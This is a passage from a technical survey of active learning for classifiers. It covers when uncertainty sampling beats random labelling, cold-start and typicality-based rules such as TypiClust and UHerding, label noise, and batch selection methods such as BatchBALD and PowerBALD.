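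$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{active}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,\mathbb{E}[xx^{\top}]$$

With $n$ labels, the variance of the estimated weights is roughly $\mathcal{I}^{-1}/n$. Twice the information per label therefore gives the same precision with half the labels. Both expressions contain $\mathbb{E}[xx^{\top}]$, which cancels, and the data efficiency is

$$\text{DE} \approx \frac{1/4}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(1-\sigma)]}$$

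This calculation leaves out the overall size of the weights. Uncertainty sampling estimates that size slowly, because examples at the boundary give little information about it. This doesn't raise the error rate, because doubling every weight doubles every score and leaves each predicted class the same.

The last step connects $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(1-\sigma)]$ to the limiting error. It assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that of the examples to which it gives a probability of 80%, 80% do belong to that class. If $p$ is the higher of the two probabilities for an example, a calibrated model is wrong on such examples $1-p$ of the time. The factor $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ equals $p(1-p)$, and $p$ lies between 0.5 and 1, so the factor lies between half of $1-p$ and all of it. Averaging over the pool gives

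$$\frac{\text{Err}}{2} \le \mathbb{E}[\sigma(1-\sigma)] \le \text{Err}$$

and therefore

$$\frac{1}{4\,\text{Err}} \lesssim \text{DE} \lesssim \frac{1}{2\,\text{Err}}$$

| Limiting error | Predicted data efficiency |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1 to 2 |
| 10% | 2.5 to 5 |
| 5% | 5 to 10 |
| 1% | 25 to 50 |

Uncertainty sampling may save no labels compared with random sampling when the lowest error a model can reach is 25%, but it should need between a tenth and a fifth as many labels when that error is 5%.

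The proof assumes many labels, because it describes both methods once they are close to the limiting error. The pool must grow faster than the number of labels, so that unlabelled examples always remain near the boundary. The logistic model must be calibrated everywhere and close to correct near the boundary. The upper limit also requires independent directions and a pool that is symmetric about the boundary.

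If the directions aren't independent, the lower limit on data efficiency becomes $s/(4\,\text{Err})$. The constant $s$ compares the spread of examples along the boundary with their spread in the rest of the pool. It falls below 1 when examples at the boundary are unusually alike in some direction and so give less information about the weights. With $s = 0.4$ and a limiting error of 10%, the guaranteed data efficiency is 1, meaning no guaranteed saving in labels.

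### How well the prediction fits

Mussmann and Liang tested the relation on 21 two-class datasets from OpenML, a public repository, each with fewer than 100 features and at least 10,000 examples. They started with 100 random labels, continued to 1,000, and used the error of a model trained on all the data as an approximation of the limiting error. Data efficiency rose with $1/\text{Err}$. The Pearson correlation was 0.79, and the Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of the datasets, was 0.67. On datasets where the error was below 10%, uncertainty sampling had a data efficiency of at least 3.

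Those datasets suited the theory. Mussmann and Liang downloaded 7,968 datasets, but more than 98% were too small for the test, so the result is weak evidence about small pools. They also capped $1/\text{Err}$ at 50 for three datasets with almost no error, where the uncapped values ranged from 190 to 27,000. The Pearson correlation depends on that cap, but the rank correlation should barely change without it.

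They also simulated two round clusters of points, one per class, with centres at $-\mu$ and $+\mu$ along one axis and a standard deviation of 1. With $\mu = 0.8$, the clusters overlap so much that the best possible classifier gets about 21% of points wrong, and data efficiency never reached 1.1. With $\mu = 2.3$, the lowest possible error is about 1%, and uncertainty sampling needed about 200 labels to match random sampling with 1,000.

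The simulations match the formula in the direction of the effect but not in its size. For an error of 21%, the formula gives a data efficiency of 1.2 to 2.4. For an error of 1.1%, it gives 23 to 47, but the simulated value was only about 5 and still rising at 1,000 labels. The formula describes what happens as the number of labels grows very large, and the simulation was still far from that limit.

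Data efficiency also seems to fall as error rises for neural networks. Mussmann and Liang cite experiments by Geifman and El-Yaniv in which data efficiency was about 6 on MNIST (1% error), 2 on CIFAR-10 (10%) and 1 on CIFAR-100 (35%). The derivation covers neither neural networks nor tasks with more than two classes, so this is only suggestive. The relation may also explain some of the near-ties on Movie Reviews in Lowell and colleagues' experiments. Their LSTM still misclassified a third of the reviews with 20% of the pool labelled. If its limiting error were close to that, the formula would predict a data efficiency between 0.8 and 1.5.

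More general theory also links low error to large savings. Hanneke proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that a specially designed active learner can improve on random sampling for every class of models. The leading term of its label count is that of random sampling multiplied by a factor proportional to the lowest error any model in the class can reach. Smaller terms can still matter when labels are few, and the proof gives no guarantee for margin or entropy sampling.

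The benefit of active learning depends on the kind of noise as well as the amount. *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* considers methods that assume only that class probabilities vary smoothly across examples. Under a standard condition on the noise, no active learner can learn at a faster rate than random sampling in commonly studied settings. That condition allows regions where two classes are exactly equally likely. An active learner could use many labels there without improving its accuracy, because either prediction is as good as the other.

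### Random sampling can win without any noise

In *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions*, Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2022) proved that random sampling can beat active learning even when every label is correct and a linear classifier could separate the classes perfectly. According to the inverse-error formula, however, savings should grow without limit as the error approaches zero. Their proof also uses logistic regression, but with more features than labels.

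An "oracle" version of margin sampling uses the true boundary to choose examples. This rules out a common explanation for why margin sampling loses to random sampling early on, that a model trained on a few labels has a poor boundary and so chooses poorly. The oracle helps greatly on simple problems. To find a cut-off point on a line with error $\epsilon$, random sampling needs on the order of $1/\epsilon$ labels, margin sampling needs on the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)$, and the oracle needs only a handful, however small $\epsilon$ is.

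In the proof, one direction determines the class and the other $d-1$ directions are random noise. With fewer labels than directions, a classifier can fit all its training labels while relying heavily on the noise. Logistic regression trained by gradient descent settles on the fit that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Give that classifier a weight of 1 on the useful direction and a total weight of $\alpha$ on the noise. Its error rises with $\alpha$, and with smaller terms left out,

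$$\alpha \approx \frac{1}{r}\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and $r$ is the average distance of the labelled examples from the true boundary.

The oracle makes $r$ much smaller than random sampling does, because it picks examples that barely differ in the one direction that matters. The classifier then separates them by their noise instead. Țifrea and colleagues showed that in a large pool, the chosen examples' distance from the boundary is at most about 6% of the average. If a tenth of the labels come from a random seed set and the oracle picks the rest, $r$ is at most about 15% of its value under random sampling, and the weight on the noise is roughly six times as large.

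Mussmann and Liang assume many labels relative to the number of features. They let the number of labels grow while the number of features stays fixed, so the estimated weights end up close to $w^*$ and Fisher information describes the remaining error. Their experiments ended with at least ten labels per feature. The assumption fails when there are fewer labels than features. The weights can then be far from $w^*$, and it matters more whether the examples show a clear difference between the classes. The absence of noise doesn't explain the reversal, since Țifrea and colleagues note that similar results hold for noisy data.

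The experiments used 15 real datasets with 100 or more features, from areas such as finance, chemistry and tissue analysis, after balancing the classes and removing every example that a linear model trained on all the data got wrong. Each run started with six random labels and added one at a time until the number of labels reached a quarter of the number of features (or 3,000, for one very wide dataset). On most of the datasets, random sampling had lower error in more than half of the runs across a broad range of budgets. Margin sampling usually moved ahead later. The oracle did worse than ordinary margin sampling, because an imperfect model picks some examples farther from the true boundary.

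They then removed the 25% or 50% of examples closest to the boundary of a model trained on the full dataset. With those examples gone, margin sampling beat random sampling at many budgets, even on the riccardo dataset, where it had done worst. This supports the mechanism in the proof, but it isn't a usable fix because nobody knows the full-data boundary before labelling. Excluding the examples nearest the current model's boundary didn't help, and mixing margin sampling with random sampling didn't remove the losses. Core-set selection did better than margin sampling but still lost to random sampling on some datasets.

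When Țifrea and colleagues restored the original class proportions and the examples they had removed, margin sampling had lower error than random sampling over a broad range of budgets. When one class is rare, a random sample contains few examples of it, while margin sampling tends to collect a more even mixture. Many real labelling projects involve rare classes, so margin sampling's losses on balanced data probably overstate its risk in those projects. The proof covers only linear models, but random sampling also had the lower error at many budgets when the team fine-tuned pretrained image networks.

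### Wrong labels near the boundary

Uncertainty sampling picks out ambiguous examples, which annotators are more likely to mislabel. In *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues (2025) simulated this with annotators whose accuracy ranged from 50% to 95%. In their simpler noise model, an annotator with accuracy $a$ gave the wrong label whenever $e(1-a)$ was at least 0.2, where $e$ was the current model's entropy for the example.

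When annotators were assigned at random, random sampling had a higher average F1 than entropy sampling on four of five datasets. Random sampling scored 0.404 to entropy sampling's 0.364 on a heart-disease dataset, and 0.904 to 0.879 on spam. Entropy sampling won on radar signals, 0.915 to 0.907. Under a second noise model, random sampling won on three of the five datasets, but both methods produced very poor classifiers, with no average F1 above 0.31.

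This simulation puts entropy sampling at an unusual disadvantage. On a two-class task, a simulated annotator with 50% accuracy always errs when the model's top probability is below about 86%, and never errs when it is higher. Real annotators find some examples harder than others, but they don't make mistakes according to how confident a particular model is.

Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, used noise that didn't depend on the model doing the selecting. The experiments compared margin sampling with random sampling for logistic regression on three two-class datasets:

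- Breast Cancer Wisconsin: 569 cases, malignant or benign
- Banknote Authentication: 1,372 banknotes
- MAGIC: 19,020 telescope events, either gamma rays or background

Each run began with 20 correct labels and added five at a time up to 120. Uy ran each comparison with 100 random seeds and gave both methods the same starting labels and test data for each seed. At every budget, Uy used cross-validation on the labels collected so far to choose the strength of regularisation, which limits the size of the weights.

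The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, averaged over the whole learning curve. With correct labels, margin sampling won on all three datasets:

| Dataset | Gain over random sampling (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 1.77 | 1.47 to 2.11 |
| Banknote | 1.45 | 1.28 to 1.64 |
| MAGIC | 1.09 | 0.44 to 1.70 |

Uy then flipped some of the labels outside the seed set in two ways. Flat noise gave every label the same chance of being wrong. Boundary noise made errors more likely near the decision boundary of a separate random forest, but kept the same average error rate over the pool and capped each label's chance of being wrong at 45%. The average error rates ranged from 2.5% to 30%.

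On Breast Cancer, boundary noise cut margin sampling's advantage by 0.84 to 1.26 points more than flat noise did at the six rates from 2.5% to 20%. Uy found no reliable difference on Banknote or MAGIC at any of the eight rates. Margin sampling's advantage, averaged over the whole curve, stayed positive on every dataset, even with 30% noise. Ambiguous examples with unreliable labels can therefore weaken uncertainty sampling without making it worse than random sampling.

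The loss on Breast Cancer could have two causes. Margin sampling may collect more wrong labels because it picks examples where errors are common, or a wrong label near the boundary may do more damage than one elsewhere. Extra checks on uncertain examples would reduce the number of errors, but if errors near the boundary do more damage, the selection rule might also need to change.

To separate the causes, Uy measured the share of labels collected by margin sampling that were wrong at the end of its runs with boundary noise. Uy then did new runs with flat noise, setting the rate to give the same share on average. If errors near the boundary do extra harm, boundary noise should still produce less accurate models when the shares are equal.

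Boundary noise didn't reliably reduce margin sampling's accuracy more than matched flat noise on any dataset. After correction for the 24 tests, the only two clear differences were on MAGIC, where margin sampling was more accurate with boundary noise, by 1.38 points at a 10% noise rate and 1.89 points at 15%. The number of wrong labels is therefore the simpler explanation for the loss on Breast Cancer, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Uy matched the average share of errors only at 120 labels, so the shares could differ earlier in the runs. The random forest's boundary may also lie some distance from the logistic model's, so points near one may not be near the other.

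That gap between boundaries may help explain why Uy's results are much more favorable to uncertainty sampling than those of Ahadi and colleagues. Ahadi and colleagues tied mistakes directly to the selecting model's uncertainty, so entropy sampling selects as many of them as possible. The overlap between real annotators' mistakes and a model's uncertain examples will vary between projects, and neither simulation measures it.

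### The winner can depend on the metric

On MAGIC, margin sampling was better by one measure and worse by others, even with correct labels. These are the differences from random sampling at 120 labels:

| Metric | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | +1.12 |
| Average precision | −2.21 |
| Gamma rays found, 1% false positives | −3.20 |
| Gamma rays found, 2% false positives | −5.19 |
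| Gamma rays found, 5% false positives | −8.31 |
| Gamma rays found, 10% false positives | −9.23 |

Balanced accuracy measures how well the model separates gamma rays from background events at one threshold. Average precision measures how well it ranks gamma rays above background events. The last four rows give the share of gamma rays the model finds while wrongly accepting no more than a set percentage of background events. All six confidence intervals exclude zero, though Uy treated these comparisons as descriptive and didn't adjust them for multiple testing.

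The measures on which margin sampling lost are important for this dataset. According to its documentation, accepting a background event as a gamma ray is worse than missing a gamma ray, and the relevant false-positive rates are from 1% to 10%. An astronomer who followed that guidance would choose random sampling, even though margin sampling had better balanced accuracy.

Uy doesn't identify the cause. Estimating the weights' overall size slowly can't cause the loss by itself, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. A more likely cause is that a straight boundary doesn't fit the telescope data well. Margin sampling would then fit the weights to events near the 50% threshold. It labels few of the events that the model classifies with high confidence, but performance under a strict limit on false positives depends on those events. Mussmann and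 Liang's formula wouldn't predict the loss in either case, because it covers only classification errors.

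## Why small and large labelling budgets favour opposite choices

Whether active learning or random sampling does better can also change as labels accumulate. In Ghose and Nguyen's study, active learning lost mostly when few examples had been labelled. One reason is that uncertainty sampling needs a fairly good model to choose well, and a new project doesn't have one. Hard examples may also be the wrong ones to label first, even with a perfect way to identify them.

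### The cold start

Researchers call the poor performance of active learning with few labels the cold-start problem. A neural network trained on ten or twenty images can fit all of them and still make wrong predictions with high confidence on most others. Its uncertainty is then a poor guide to which labels would help.

Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, tested whether better uncertainty estimates would make uncertainty sampling work with a small budget. They trained one network on every label in CIFAR-10 and used its margins to choose images for a second network, which started with ten labels and received ten more per round. Averaged over 100 trained networks, choosing the images with the smallest margins did even worse than ordinary uncertainty sampling, so unreliable estimates were probably not the only problem. Hacohen and colleagues suggest that ordinary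 uncertainty sampling did less damage because its estimates were so poor that it behaved more like random sampling. Choosing images by the same margins worked well with a large budget.

The fully trained network's margins show which images remain hard after 50,000 labels, so the experiment rules out the idea that a small budget is best spent on those images. It doesn't prove that a perfect estimate of a 20-label network's own uncertainty would fail, because that network may be unsure about quite different images. The oracle version of margin sampling that Țifrea and colleagues tested on linear models also did worse than the ordinary version.

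### A model with an easy and a hard region

Hacohen and colleagues explain the reversal with a simple model. They divide the data into an easy region and a hard region, and a separate learner handles each one. The model has these parts:

- $p$ is the share of the data in the easy region, so $1-p$ is the share in the hard region.
- $m$ is the total number of labels, with $m_1$ in the easy region and $m_2$ in the hard one.
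- $E(x)$ is the error in the easy region after $x$ labels there. It falls steadily towards zero.
- $\alpha$ is the value of a label in the hard region relative to one in the easy region. If $\alpha = 0.1$, the hard region needs ten times as many labels to reach the same error.

The error over all the data is

$$E_{\mathcal{D}}(m) = p\,E(m_1) + (1-p)\,E(\alpha m_2)$$

Random sampling splits the labels in proportion to the size of the regions, so $m_1 = pm$ and $m_2 = (1-p)m$. To see whether a different split would be better, compare what one more label achieves in each region. Write $E'$ for the slope of $E$, which is negative. An extra label lowers the total error by about $-p\,E'(pm)$ in the easy region and by about $-\alpha(1-p)\,E'(\alpha(1-p)m)$ in the hard one. The easy region is the better choice when the first quantity is larger, which gives the threshold test:

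$$\frac{E'(pm)}{E'(\alpha(1-p)m)} > \frac{\alpha(1-p)}{p}$$

When the left side is smaller than the right, extra labels should go to the hard region.

Hacohen and colleagues work through the case $E(m) = e^{-m}$ with $p = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. The left side becomes $e^{-0.8m}/e^{-0.02m} = e^{-0.78m}$, and the right side is $0.1 \times 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.025$. The two are equal at $m = \ln(40)/0.78 \approx 4.73$. Below that point it helps to favour the easy region, and above it the same choice does harm. Moving 0.1 units of labelling from one region to the other on either side of the threshold has these effects on the total error:

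| $m$ | Random sampling | 0.1 moved to the easy region | 0.1 moved to the hard region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.354 | 0.340 | 0.369 |
| 10 | 0.1640 | 0.1656 | 0.1624 |

At $m = 2$ the easy region still has plenty of error, and each label reduces it quickly. By $m = 10$ the easy region contributes only 0.0003 to the total error, so more labels there would reduce the total by almost nothing. Labels reduce error slowly in the hard region, but nearly all the remaining error is there.

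Since $E(m) = e^{-m}$, one unit of $m$ is the number of labels it takes to cut the easy region's error by 63%. If that takes 100 labels, the threshold is about 473 labels.

The error curve doesn't have to be exponential for the switch to occur. With $E(m) = 1/(1+m)$ and the same $p$ and $\alpha$, the threshold moves to about 7.9. Hacohen and colleagues prove that a switch from the easy to the hard region occurs for a broad class of error curves, though for some of them the preferred region could switch back and forth several times.

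In the model, the order reverses when the easy region's share of the data, $p$, is below $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, or about 9% for $\alpha = 0.1$. It is then better to favour the hard region first and the easy one later, because a small region contributes little to the total error and learning it quickly reduces that error only slightly.

The model also simplifies several things that matter in practice. It assumes that labels in one region don't improve predictions in the other, whereas a neural network uses the same features for easy and hard images. Both regions follow the same learning curve at different speeds, and enough labels remove all the error, so the model ignores label noise. It also assumes that someone can tell which region an example belongs to before labelling it. The model shows why a reversal is plausible, but nobody can use it to calculate when a real project should switch.

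### TypiClust and the case for typical examples

Hacohen and colleagues designed a rule called TypiClust for small budgets. It uses density to find easy examples, so it doesn't depend on a poorly trained classifier. An example counts as typical if it has many close neighbours in the pool.

They justify this with an idealised nearest-neighbour classifier. It is always right within a short distance of a labelled example and guesses among $k$ classes everywhere else, so its error is $(k-1)/k$ times the share of the data outside those neighbourhoods. A label in a crowded area therefore removes more error than one in a sparse area, as long as the neighbourhoods don't overlap.

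TypiClust works in three steps:

1. Train a network on the unlabelled pool by self-supervised learning, a kind of training that gets its targets from the images themselves. The network's second-to-last layer supplies the features.
2. Divide the pool into clusters. The number of clusters equals the number of existing labels plus the size of the new batch, so there are always enough clusters without a label.
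3. Take the largest clusters that have no label and pick the most typical example from each.

The typicality of an example $x$ is the inverse of its average distance to its $K$ nearest neighbours, with $K = 20$:

$$\text{Typicality}(x) = \Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{x_i \in K\text{-NN}(x)} \lVert x - x_i \rVert\Big)^{-1}$$

None of these steps needs a label, so TypiClust can also choose the seed set.

In 2022 results on several image datasets, with an average of one to ten labels per class in each round, the older active learning rules did no better than random sampling and sometimes did worse, while TypiClust clearly beat it. The gain was largest with FlexMatch, which trains on both labelled and unlabelled images. With only ten labels chosen by TypiClust, FlexMatch reached 93.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which Hacohen and colleagues describe as an improvement of 39.4% over random selection.

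Better coverage of the classes explains some of that gain. Ten random images include only about 6.5 of CIFAR-10's ten classes on average. But TypiClust also beat random samples with equal numbers from every class, so the choice of images within a class seems to matter too. TypiClust did worse when it picked a random image from each cluster. It also did worse when it picked the most typical images without clustering, because many of those were nearly the same.

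TypiClust lost its advantage as the budget grew. Once every large group of images has a few labels, another typical image adds little.

### Uncertainty Herding, one rule for all budgets

A team could start with TypiClust and switch to uncertainty sampling later, but it would need to know when. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (Hacohen and Weinshall, 2023) tries to detect the right moment from the data. *Uncertainty Herding* (Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland, 2024) instead introduces a single rule, UHerding, that gradually shifts from selecting typical examples to selecting uncertain ones.

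UHerding gives a set of labelled examples $S$ the score

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} U(x_n)\,\max_{x' \in S} k_\sigma(x_n, x')$$

Here $N$ is the number of pool examples, $U(x_n)$ is the model's uncertainty about example $x_n$, and $k_\sigma$ is the similarity between two examples. The similarity is 1 when their features are identical and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by the radius $\sigma$. The score is high when every uncertain example has a labelled one nearby. UHerding repeatedly adds the example that raises the score most.

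Two settings change with the budget. The first is a temperature, a number that divides the model's raw outputs before they become probabilities. UHerding holds back some labelled examples and picks the temperature at which the model's confidence best matches its accuracy on them. With few labels the model is poor and the best temperature is high, which makes all the probabilities nearly equal. $U$ is then almost constant, and the rule simply covers the pool. Bae and colleagues had earlier published this coverage-only rule as MaxHerding.

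The other setting is the radius, which UHerding defines as the smallest distance between any two labelled examples. The radius shrinks as labels accumulate. Eventually each labelled example covers almost nothing but itself, so the score becomes a sum of the chosen examples' uncertainties and the rule is essentially uncertainty sampling.

Bae and colleagues trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet. They also fine-tuned pretrained networks on two datasets, and on ImageNet they trained a small classifier on fixed features from DINO, a self-supervised model. These are some of the average differences from random sampling, in accuracy points:

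| Rule | CIFAR-10, low | CIFAR-10, high | CIFAR-100, low | CIFAR-100, high | ImageNet, low | ImageNet, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −0.4 | +2.5 | −0.3 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +0.9 |
| TypiClust | +3.7 | −0.8 | +3.3 | −0.1 | +4.9 | −9.9 |
| MaxHerding | +5.0 | +0.1 | +4.1 | −2.2 | +10.6 | −1.2 |
| UHerding | +5.5 | +3.0 | +5.5 | +2.1 | +11.2 | +2.0 |

TypiClust and MaxHerding do well with few labels and badly with many. Margin sampling does the opposite on the two CIFAR datasets, though on ImageNet it beats random sampling at both budgets. UHerding has the largest gain in every column. When Bae and colleagues kept the temperature and radius fixed, UHerding fell slightly behind MaxHerding at low budgets and behind margin sampling at high ones, so most of its reliability comes from adjusting them.

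UHerding users therefore don't have to choose when to switch, but the examples it picks still change from typical to uncertain. Its gains are much larger at low budgets. With many labels, it beats margin sampling by only 0.5 to 1.1 points in the table.

Bae and colleagues drew the line between low and high budgets by hand, describing the low range as the one where coverage rules win and the high range as the one where uncertainty rules win. The reversal in the table is partly a product of how they chose these ranges, so it can't show how many labels are needed before uncertainty rules overtake coverage rules. UHerding's lead doesn't depend on that choice, because it holds in all the ranges.

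*A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (Machnio, Nielsen and Ghazi, 2026) was less favourable to UHerding. It ranked UHerding against other rules on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, and no rule led throughout. TypiClust led at the start, UHerding moved up the ranking in the middle, and uncertainty rules were about as good by the end. The rankings don't show the size of the gaps, so UHerding may have been close behind when it wasn't first.

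### The switch in models that never train

The clearest recent test uses tabular foundation models, which make predictions about tables of data. These models learn in advance from many synthetic tables. For a new task, they take the labelled rows and the rows to be predicted as input and return their answers without further training.

In *When, Where, How*, Frey (2026) compared ten selection rules on 20 datasets using TabICL, one of these models. Each run started with one labelled row per class and added ten rows at a time, up to 100 labels or, on the smallest datasets, half the pool. Frey repeated each run with ten random seeds and measured Cohen's kappa, accuracy corrected for chance agreement.

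For roughly the first 40 labels, the best rule was one called Hybrid. It takes the more uncertain half of the pool, groups those rows into clusters and labels the row nearest the centre of each. Two new rules then overtook it:

- TANN finds the test rows about which the model is least sure and labels the nearest pool row to each. It passed Hybrid at about 50 labels.
- EPIC tries each possible label for a pool row and estimates how much knowing the label would reduce the uncertainty of the predictions for the test rows. It passed Hybrid at about 60 labels.

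When Frey repeated the study with another model, TabPFN, EPIC passed Hybrid at about 70 labels. On the eight datasets with the largest pools, Hybrid was ahead with 1% of the pool labelled, the two were level at 2%, and EPIC was ahead at 5% and 10%.

TANN and EPIC use the test rows, without their labels, and Hybrid doesn't. This could account for some of their later lead, but not for why they trailed early, since they had the test rows from the start. Margin sampling is a fairer comparison for Hybrid because it doesn't see the test rows either. In Frey's figures, Hybrid leads margin sampling by about 0.015 when averaged over the whole learning curve but trails it by about 0.015 at the final budget, so a small reversal remains.

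These models never change their weights, so unstable training on a handful of examples can't fully explain the cold start. Frey suggests that with very few labelled rows, the model's predictions contain too little information to guide selection.

Frey counts Hybrid as a diversity rule, but half of it is based on uncertainty. Core-set selection, which uses only distance, did worse than random sampling on average over the learning curve. This suggests that spreading labels out isn't enough, and that it also matters which rows represent each part of the pool. Core-set selection picks the row farthest from everything labelled so far, which is often an unusual one, whereas TypiClust picks a row in a dense part of the pool.

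The averages also hide large differences between datasets. *Active In-Context Learning for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) introduced the 20-dataset comparison that Frey used and found no rule that was consistently best up to 100 labels. With TabPFN, random sampling matched or beat every active rule on three of the datasets (glass types, bank marketing and tic-tac-toe).

### How many labels it takes

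Machnio and colleagues tried to find the budget at which the better choice switches on image datasets, without deciding in advance what counts as a low budget. They started from an upper limit on a model's error, whose terms include the error on the labelled examples and the difference between the labelled sample and the pool. As labels accumulated, they tracked measurable substitutes for these terms, such as the distance from pool images to their nearest labelled neighbours. They then fitted straight lines to the results and noted where the slopes changed.

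Their theory has three phases. Typical examples help most in the first, broad coverage in the second and uncertain examples in the third. These are the numbers of labels at which the slopes changed, depending on how many breaks they allowed:

| Dataset and model | One break | Two breaks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | 6,700 | 5,000 and 8,300 |
| CIFAR-100, trained from scratch | 17,700 | 6,700 and 37,900 |
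| CIFAR-100, self-supervised features | 10,600 | 700 and 11,000 |
| ISIC | 7,000 | 7,000 and 10,000 |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of images, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, and its final phase starts after more than four times as many labels. Using features from SimCLR, a self-supervised method, lowers the starting point on CIFAR-100 from 37,900 labels to 11,000. A model that begins with good features needs fewer labels before its uncertainty becomes useful.

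The exact counts are less certain than the direction of these changes. Machnio and colleagues chose a fit with two breaks because it gave a simpler account, although their statistical criterion for comparing fits kept improving with three or four. With one break, the self-supervised features bring the switch forward from 17,700 labels to 10,600, a much smaller change than with two. And 37,900 labels is about three-quarters of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images, so a project that labels that many can leave only about a quarter unlabelled.

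The evidence for the middle phase is the weakest. Machnio and colleagues found that core-set selection overtook TypiClust on CIFAR-100 between about 5,000 and 25,000 labels. But Bae and colleagues found that core-set selection did worse than random sampling at low, middle and high budgets on every dataset they tested, including by 11 points at middle budgets on CIFAR-100. The results from Huseljic and colleagues described earlier are inconsistent even on whether core-set selection does better early or late.

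Machnio and colleagues also built a rule that switched from TypiClust to core-set selection and then to uncertainty sampling at the breaks they had found. It improved on the fixed rules, but they calculated the breaks from completed runs, which a team labelling new data wouldn't have.

### Early selection depends on the features

Rules such as TypiClust use features from another model instead of the classifier's poor early predictions, so they do badly when those features are unsuitable. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Machnio and colleagues found that TypiClust barely beat random sampling when it used features from BYOL, a self-supervised method. When it used features from MoCo v3, another such method, accuracy exceeded 50% at the same budget.

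*MedCAL-Bench* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested seven rules for choosing which medical images to label before any labels exist, using features from 14 pretrained models on seven datasets. Random sampling beat some of the rules on every dataset. The best rule for outlining organs and lesions labels the image nearest the centre of each cluster, much like TypiClust. A different rule was best for classifying whole images.

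In one test, a network was trained to outline the spleen using labels for 2% of the image slices in a set of scans. Its average Dice score, which measures overlap with the true outline, was calculated across seven rules for choosing the slices. The average was 35% when the rules used features from the larger of two DINOv2 models and 60% when they used features from a version of SAM2. The features affected only which slices were labelled, and the network trained on those slices was the same each time. Models pretrained on medical images gave no consistent advantage over general ones.

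With the right features, six of the seven rules could beat random sampling on every dataset. But a team with no labels cannot directly test which of 14 models suits its data.

Even with strong pretrained features, existing selection rules seem to miss many of the best early choices. Huseljic and colleagues built an oracle that generates 100 candidate batches per round, mostly with these rules, and keeps the one that gives the highest test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with ten labels per round and DINOv2 features, it beat random sampling by up to about 20 points. On harder datasets, it was also well ahead of every ordinary rule in the early rounds. The oracle is scored on the same test images it uses to choose batches, so some of its lead comes from fitting the test set.

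## Near-duplicates and examples the model cannot learn

The oracle that Huseljic and colleagues built evaluates whole batches of examples. Most acquisition functions score examples one at a time, and annotators then label those with the highest scores. These may be near-copies of one another, in which case labeling one would have been as useful as labeling ten. They may also be examples the model can't learn, whose scores stay high however many of them annotators label.

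### Why top-scoring batches repeat themselves

If a photograph confuses a model, another one taken a second later will confuse it about as much, and both will be near the top of the ranking. Suppose four networks fit the labels collected so far equally well, and they give these probabilities that an image belongs to the first of two classes:

| Image | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | BALD score |
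|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| B, a near-copy of A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.37 |

With a batch of two, BALD picks A and B because they have the highest scores. But the label for A rules out two of the networks, and the two that remain agree about B, so the second label adds nothing. A label for C would help to decide between them. The labels for A and B together give 0.69 nats of information about which network is right, although the two scores add up to 1.39. The labels for A and C give 1.06 nats.

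*BatchBALD* avoids the double counting by scoring the batch as a whole. With $\omega$ for the network's weights and $y_1, \dots, y_b$ for the unknown labels of the batch, the score is

$$H(y_1, \dots, y_b) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{b} H(y_i \mid \omega)\Big]$$

The first term is the entropy of all the labels together. For A and B it is 0.69 instead of 1.39, because their labels always match. A greedy procedure builds the batch one image at a time and reaches at least 63% of the best possible score. This still takes a lot of computation, because ten images with ten possible classes have ten billion combinations of labels. The procedure computes the entropy exactly for roughly the first four images, then estimates it from 10,000 sampled combinations.

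The gains are clearest when the pool contains duplicates. One experiment in *BatchBALD* used a pool with three slightly noisy copies of every MNIST digit and simulated annotation in batches of ten. BALD did worse than random sampling, while the joint score worked well. On ordinary MNIST, the joint score needed a median of 90 labels to reach 90% accuracy and 200 to reach 95%, compared with 120 and 250 for BALD. BALD also failed to beat random sampling on EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits with 47 classes, even with batches of five. Its selections covered the classes less evenly than the joint score's did.

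### Adding noise to the scores

Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, proposed a remedy that needs much less compute. Scores go out of date within a batch, because each new label would change the model if it were retrained immediately. When they added MNIST labels one at a time, the images that initially scored in the top 1% tended to rank low after about 50 more labels, because the model had by then learned from similar images.

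Their method adds random noise to the logarithm of each score $s_i$ and then takes the highest results. With a suitable kind of noise, this is the same as drawing examples without replacement with

$$P(i) \propto s_i^{\,\beta}$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives random sampling, and a very large $\beta$ gives the ordinary top scorers. With BALD scores, the method is called PowerBALD. With $\beta = 1$ and a pool of just A, B and C, PowerBALD would pick both A and B about 52% of the time, whereas BALD always does. PowerBALD gives lower-scoring examples a chance without looking for duplicates, which spreads the batch more widely in a large pool where many different images have fairly high scores.

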